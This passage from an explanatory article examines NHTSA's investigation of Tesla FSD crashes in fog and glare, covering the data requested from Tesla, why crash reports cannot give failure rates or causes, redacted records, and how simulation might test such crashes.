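- the greatest distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with the visibility or fog density where Tesla has it;
- how long the software takes to recognise reduced visibility and alert the driver;
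- for each crash, the software version, the speed at impact, the time since the last visibility alert, and any video and vehicle logs;
- what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes caused more missed detections.

The detection distances would be the most useful. With them, an engineer could use the braking formula from the van example to calculate the speed at which FSD can no longer stop in a given fog.

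The letter also uses the phrase "triggering conditions", but to mean the conditions that make Tesla's warning system respond. ISO uses it to mean conditions that lead to hazardous behaviour. Fog that the warning system does not respond to may therefore be a triggering condition in ISO's sense but not in the sense used in that part of the letter.

The answers were due on 12 August. Tesla asked for more time, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including the crash data and Tesla's test records. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis, and no recall seems to have followed. Transport Topics had noted in March that the upgrade could give NHTSA grounds to seek a recall.

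### What a crash report can establish

A crash report can establish that the system was on, that there was fog or glare, and that the car hit something. Several reports together can show a pattern, and NHTSA's finding that alerts came late or not at all is stronger evidence than any single crash. With video and vehicle logs, investigators can also see whether the software had detected the vehicle ahead.

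The reports do not give a failure rate, because nobody files a report when a car drives through fog without incident. Nine crashes would be about one per 110,000 trips if cars using FSD made a million trips through such fog, but about one per 1,100 if they made 10,000. NHTSA asked Tesla for total mileage by month, model and driving mode, but not by weather, so even a complete answer would not show how much of the driving was in fog.

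The count of nine is also uncertain. Seven of the crashes came from mandatory manufacturer reports or the media, and two from Tesla. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented a uniform search for such crashes, and NHTSA believes these limits may have led to under-reporting. In 2025, NHTSA also opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports, which the company attributed to a data collection fault that it had since fixed (NHTSA, 2025).

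The cause of a crash is even harder to establish. Glare that blinds a camera may blind the driver too, and a driver who supervises the system is supposed to brake when it doesn't. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they had to step in. Failures of perception, warning and driver attention may therefore all contribute to a crash, and knowing the weather is not enough to separate them.

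Public records often contain less than investigators have. In NHTSA's file on the Tesla case, the memo *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one of Tesla's answers has no public version because the company requested confidentiality for all of it. OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026) describes two fatal crashes from October 2025 in which Teslas stopped on motorways, with driver assistance verified as on, and were then hit from behind by other vehicles. Tesla withheld the narrative and the software version. The cars may have braked for something that was not there, or the drivers may have fallen ill or asleep. Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026) raised the same problem of redacted records with three further deaths.

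Even an apparently clear case can be uncertain. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. According to Digital Trends, investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active at impact, or that darkness, flares or flashing lights affected the cameras.

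The NHTSA investigation also has limited bearing on the lidar searches. It concerns cameras, and its definition of reduced visibility covers only conditions that the car cannot clear, whereas wipers may clear ordinary rain. It offers no evidence for or against the rain failures that PAST found.

A road crash in fog involves real weather, a real sensor and a hazardous outcome, but unlike a simulated failure, it can't be rerun without the fog. A tester with the video, the speed and an estimate of the visibility could rebuild the scene in a closed-loop simulator and run it 59 times in fog and 59 times in clear air. The result would depend on the fog model, and camera models probably make fog too mild. If the simulated car crashed about as often in clear air, the tester would have to look for another cause, such as an unusual vehicle ahead.
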